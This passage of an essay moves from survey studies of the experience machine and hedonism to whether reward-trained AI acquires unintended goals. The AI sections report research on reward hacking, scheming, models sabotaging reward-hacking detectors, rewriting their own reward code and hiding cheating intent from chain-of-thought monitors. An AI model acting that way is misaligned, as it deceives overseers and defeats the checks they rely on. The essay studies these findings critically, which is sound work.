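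Weijers tried to remove the bias step by step. Cutting irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do raised it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half her life in a machine raised it by 12 more, to 55%. Only the last step deals with the status quo directly, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias. Status quo bias therefore seems to account for between 30% and 60% of the 40-point increase.

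Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving a familiar life also means leaving the people in it. Weijers followed this up with two online surveys in the United States, which asked people what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine. A separate group of 101 were also told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

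In both surveys, the machine offered a "vastly more enjoyable" life, including time with convincing copies of the people respondents loved. A pure hedonist should have accepted both offers. The 26-point difference suggests that many people wanted the company of their actual friends, not just the experience of having friends, and that people care less about reality once those friends are gone. These percentages may overstate how much people care about pleasure, because someone can think the machine would be best for her and still refuse it for the sake of her children.

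Two other results help separate pleasure from contact with reality. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing how they perceive the world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. In a 2017 study by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of participants said that a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine. Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, so his result is weak evidence of how much they valued reality. But if they had cared only about pleasure, they would have had to guess, and guessing would not have produced such a large majority.

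### What a refusal can and cannot refute

Smith also complained that the participants in the earlier studies were students, and that imagining an offer is different from facing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses both points, arguing that the studies are meant to improve philosophers' judgments about what is valuable, not to predict what people would do. But a theory about what people actually want does need to predict what they would do, so Smith's objections are stronger here, and nobody knows how many people would get into a real machine.

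Even so, psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone. In Weijers's clearest version of the offer, 58% still refused, and a hedonist has to explain every refusal as a misunderstanding, a lack of trust, or a wish to avoid some displeasure.

Displeasure is the most promising of these explanations. The thought of entering the machine might be distressing, and people do put off the dentist to avoid a little discomfort, even though they will suffer more later. But if a woman dreads the machine because she would never see her real brother again, her dread depends on wanting to see him, much as the football supporter's delight depends on wanting her team to win. The displeasure may affect her choice, but it doesn't turn her desire for her brother's company into a desire for pleasure.

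She may still have learned to want to see her brother through the pleasure of his company over thirty years. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine, so refusing it is no threat to hedonism. Garson's distinction shows why that doesn't follow. Even if Silverstein is right about how her desire arose, it is still a desire to see her brother. When she refuses the machine, she gives up pleasure to keep something else, which someone whose only terminal goal was pleasure would not do.

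The experience machine cannot test Silverstein's claim about the origin of desires, because the people offered it are adults who have already formed theirs. A test would have to remove the pleasure and wait to see whether the desire faded. If a woman stopped enjoying both her brother's visits and the thought of them, Garson's theory predicts that she would eventually stop wanting him to come.

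## What evolution's example shows about AI trained by reward

Engineers decide what earns an AI system reward and can change the rule later, so they can test whether it still pursues a goal that is no longer rewarded. A similar test on a person would mean switching off a woman's enjoyment of her brother's company to see whether she still wants him to visit, which nobody can do. Engineers also have a practical reason to care what goals an AI system develops, since people now let such systems write software and act for them.

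The best-known AI systems are language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a score for the model's answers or actions. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score.

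### The warning from evolution

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version of the warning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered training that produces a program which itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The training favours programs that score well, but doesn't set their goals directly. They compared this to natural selection, which favoured human brains for their effects on fitness but produced brains that plan for other things. In one of their examples, engineers train a robot to clean floors, and it comes to value having dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds a potted plant, where it can collect more dirt by vacuuming the soil than by cleaning the floor.

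In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the comparison to AI far more capable than people. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers who design a machine from first principles. It guesses that today's AIs are acquiring strange impulses, a bit like a squirrel's, and that a more powerful AI would inherit a mess of badly aimed goals. In Hanson's paraphrase (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), the book's core claim is that how a mind was trained tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, someone who knew only how humans evolved could hardly have foreseen our taste for ice cream and sucralose, or our use of contraception.

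The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks the book's argument into three steps. First, current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn reward. Second, the world such an AI wants most is one that humans would find almost worthless. Third, a superintelligent AI could take over and get what it wants, so building one would lead to that world.

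Evolution is evidence mainly for the first step, because it proves that a process can favour one thing for hundreds of millions of years and produce creatures that want other things. But we can't learn from a single case how often this happens. Animals didn't know which acts led to descendants, and genes had no way to specify the concept, so animals did not come to want descendants. How much we should worry about AI depends on whether it has the same problems.

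### Whether training resembles selection or a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that training an AI is much more like an animal's learning within its lifetime than like the selection of its genome. Steven Byrnes prefers the same comparison.

| In animals | If training resembles selection | If training resembles a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The model's weights | The learning program and reward function that engineers write |
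| Learning during a life | Whatever the model works out while in use | The training itself |

Pope supposes that a brain makes two changes per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and selection makes one small adjustment to the genes of the species. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model, and can inspect and correct it as they go.

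Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. On this view, a woman who uses contraception learned what she wants in the modern world, from her own rewards and experiences. Contraception is therefore a misleading example of how a creature trained in one environment can misbehave in another.

Pope is right about the mechanics, but his comparison is only partly reassuring. Learning from reward over a lifetime can produce addiction. The woman learned from a reward function that evolved before reliable contraception, and engineers can also write a reward function that fits their purposes badly. Engineers can train against an unwanted taste once they notice it, whereas natural selection could not have penalised a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. But they may not notice every unwanted taste.

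*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* goes further and draws the opposite lesson from the example. If selection favoured an interest in sex, then people who want sex are doing what selection favoured, and a trained AI should likewise mostly do what its training favoured. That may well be true, but it would still be a problem if training had favoured flattering the user, because the AI would then mostly flatter users.

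### Minds that already have the concepts

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that evolution selected among genomes, which build brains that then learn values, rather than among finished minds that already understood fitness. For most of history, no human had that concept. By contrast, gradient descent adjusts a network directly, and a language model has learned what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" before its reward training begins.

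To make human evolution more like AI training, Carlsmith imagines freezing human technology and letting selection act on people for a very long time, now that they understand it. The people who eventually dominate might want genetic descendants for their own sake, want as many children as possible, or have large families to gain power for some other long-term ambition. He makes no firm prediction. Selection would be closer to AI training if it acted on whole brains that contained all these concepts from the start, and he finds it easier to imagine those brains coming to value something close to fitness.

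Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that understanding a goal is enough to make an AI adopt it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on their website, points out that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and that an AI could likewise imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. This is correct, and the last section's example of a learner that knows all about its reward signal without caring about it makes the same point. Still, training can strengthen a concept of honesty that the model already has, which makes honesty a more likely goal for it than having descendants was for evolved species. But as Turner concedes, the model has also read about reward, which makes reward a more likely goal for the same reason.

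### Humanity's numbers

Jacob Cannell thinks people have misread the example of evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to abandon reproduction, he would expect to find ruins left by earlier intelligent species that had died out.

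Commenters on his essay object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads. If half the population carries it now, about 92% will after 25 generations, even if the population has shrunk. By the relative measure, most people fall short, because they could have more children than they do.

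The commenters are right about how selection within a species works. Cannell answers that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, because humans have not gone extinct and so are not a failure by any reasonable measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that imperfect goals always lead to complete failure, but it sets a low standard. Developers want an AI to do what they ask, not just to have avoided the worst possible outcome so far. The lack of ruins is also weak evidence, since we know of only one species that has built cities.

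Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues more broadly that evolution succeeded. Across millions of species, he says, brains mostly serve the genes that built them, through many specialised desires and fears rather than one overall goal. But he cautions that AI developers can't risk as many failures as evolution produced. The animals we see descend from the survivors, and countless others died because their brains rewarded the wrong things.

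Byrnes replies that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including those an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures isn't evidence of how hard a problem is. This seems right. Animals are good evidence that a reward function can work well in the conditions that shaped it, but not that engineers will find one that keeps working when conditions change.

### Rewarding results and naming goals

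Rewarding an AI for results, such as code that passes its tests, resembles motivating an animal by pleasure, although the AI need not feel the reward. Developers choose what to reward, and the AI learns how to get it. Unlike genes, developers can also describe the goal in words.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one way to do this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, then learned from the improved versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its judgments supplied the reward for further training. The developers put the goal in writing, but training still conveyed it through examples and rewards. The model could learn to pursue what the principles describe, or only to produce answers that the judging model would rate highly.

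The documents have since become longer. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 explains the reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. These documents are good evidence of what developers want, but we have to examine the models to find out how much of it the models have learned.

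Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to read a short set of rules against deceiving people and reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, across 26 sets of tests.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
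|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The improvement was large and carried over to situations unlike those in training. But the trained models remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models suspecting they were being tested.

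Goals written in words also leave some cases unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between competing values. Twelve leading models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of them, often because the written principles conflicted or were too vague to decide the case. A person who reads "be helpful but avoid harm" has the same trouble. Hunger is a much cruder guide than a written principle, but an animal can act on it without having to interpret it.

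Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that rewards for outcomes become dangerous in very capable systems, even if developers derive those rewards from a constitution. In their mathematical model, a designer has true preferences r*, but the agent maximizes an approximation r̂. They imagine a robot controlled by a randomly set network, which falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function could rearrange the whole world to increase its reward. The danger comes from competence, and limiting the agent's ability by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

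To make r̂ safe without such limits, the designer would have to convey an enormous amount of information about r*. If her message is k bits long, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

where I is the amount of information that r̂ contains about r*. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a million such choices supply at most a million. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a safe r̂ needs an impractically large number.

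The proof applies to an agent that has a fixed goal defined by outcomes and finds the best possible plan for achieving it. Turner disputes that reward training produces such an agent, and the proof doesn't show that it does. The proof also doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do.

Carlsmith relies on a similar distinction in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that it would be disastrous for a superintelligence to pursue slightly wrong long-term aims as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as escape human control. This leaves more room for error, just as an image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough to be useful even though it makes some mistakes no human would. He admits that an AI with other long-term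 aims might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, and that relying on alien drives in smarter-than-human AIs would be extremely dangerous.

### Models that cheat on their tests

Reward hacking is earning reward without doing the intended task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and its answer was no each time.

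So o3 was not simply confused about the task, but its cheating doesn't show that it wanted reward. Training could have strengthened a habit of looking for the scoring code, much as a rat that has learned to press a lever may keep pressing it when it is no longer hungry.

In a November 2025 paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied where such habits can lead. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One trick is to make the program exit early with a signal that causes the test software to record a pass.

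The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it gave a reassuring answer while describing harmful aims in its private reasoning. They also asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it deliberately made the software less effective. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked on its own at longer tasks.

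When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated almost all the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The tricks and the rewards were much the same with or without this message. Because the message gave the model reason to think of them differently, it affected what else the model learned. This is strong evidence that a reward signal does not by itself determine what a learner comes to value. In the earlier example, too, the credit for a reward went to whatever the learner had in mind.

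The results do not show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. The results are also better evidence about the side effects of cheating than about whether the model wants reward. Sabotaging a detector earned the model nothing in the test. The model could have been protecting future rewards, but it could equally have learned to act like a character who cheats.

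### Whether the cheating aims at reward

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could all score well in training. One wants to do the intended task. Another wants something that coincided with a high score, such as gold objects in general when the only gold objects in training were coins. A third wants the reward itself. A fourth, which he calls a schemer, wants power later and treats a high score as a way to get it. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that a goal-directed AI trained with standard methods would be a schemer, if it understood its own training and was somewhat more capable than people.

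He thinks schemers are a serious possibility because so many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to score well. With so many of them, the high-scoring goal nearest to the model's current goals may be a schemer's. But early training pushes a model toward the intended task, so goals close to that task may be nearer than any schemer's. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may not be able to reach a schemer's goal if only the complete change would raise the score.

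We can test whether a model wants reward or only has a habit of cheating by giving it a way to get reward that it has never practised. Mia Taylor and colleagues came close to this test in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an essay with keywords that a grader was counting. When the models could choose their grader, they tended to pick the less knowledgeable one. When asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote ones that gave high scores for anything. Neither behaviour was in the examples. But the models had learned by imitating text, not from rewards, so they may have been continuing a pattern of acting like a cheat.

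In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from flattering the user to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A model without the earlier training never did this in 100,000 attempts. In 7 of the 45 cases, the model also hid what it had done. The experiment is more direct evidence about whether a model wants reward, because the model changed the reward itself and not just its work. However, a learner that wanted reward above all else would surely have rewritten the code more often than about once in 700 attempts.

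A model can be trained to aim at a scorer's approval. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model on invented documents about 52 odd preferences of the programs that score AI answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences. It also exploited the other five, which it had learned about only from the documents. It was acting on what it had learned about scoring well, as a learner aiming for a high score would. But the researchers had set out to build such a model, so their result doesn't show that this goal is common.

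In 2026, METR investigated AI agents that had broken out of a test, and judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. We would expect this of a model that wants reward, but also of one that has learned that understanding the scorer usually helps.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes argues that AI researchers have put great effort into learning methods and far too little into what to reward. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he criticises reward functions that depend only on what an observer could see from outside the AI. If trainers penalise an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

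In an invented example, a lie earns 1 if nobody notices and costs 4 if someone does. If the chance of detection is p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

so lying pays whenever p is below 20%. Trainers who catch 30% of lies might think they were safe, since a lie then earns −0.5 on average. But suppose they catch 60% of lies in half of the situations and none in the rest. A learner that can tell the situations apart will earn most by being honest in the first half and lying in the second.

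Penalising bad thoughts, an obvious remedy, can fail in the same way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning the intention.

Byrnes looks to human social instincts for a better reward function. On his theory, innate circuits respond to what a person is thinking, so she can feel ashamed even if nobody is watching. A reward function that worked this way would give an AI a reason to be honest even when it could get away with lying. Byrnes has not worked out how to build one. He thinks he is making gradual progress but accepts that there may be no good solution. His proposals are for future AI that keeps learning throughout its life, as a brain does. Such a system might start with good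 goals and no longer have them six months later.

### Whether language models have drives at all

Heylighen thinks that much of this worry is misplaced. Living things have to keep rebuilding their bodies or die, and natural selection gave them drives that serve this need. A language model doesn't maintain itself. It produces text for people, and its goals come from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. It has also absorbed human values from what people have written, and he argues that it needs them to tell what is relevant. He thinks the real challenge is making sure that language models apply these values intelligently.

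He also argues that no real system could maximize a realistic measure of value, because the number of possibilities to compare grows far too quickly. This contradicts a central assumption of Marklund and colleagues, whose agent always finds the best plan. He is surely right that no physical system can compare every plan. But a system can do harm without finding the best plan, just as a person can rob a bank without working out the best way to get rich.

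His account of drives is a good reason not to assume that an AI will fear death or seek status just because evolved animals do, but it is less convincing for models after reward training. The person who asked o3 for a faster program did not ask it to interfere with the timer, and o3 could identify this as something she didn't want. Something in its training had given a high score more weight than her request. Whether we call that a drive or a habit, it didn't come from the prompt, and the model acquired it without having a body to protect.
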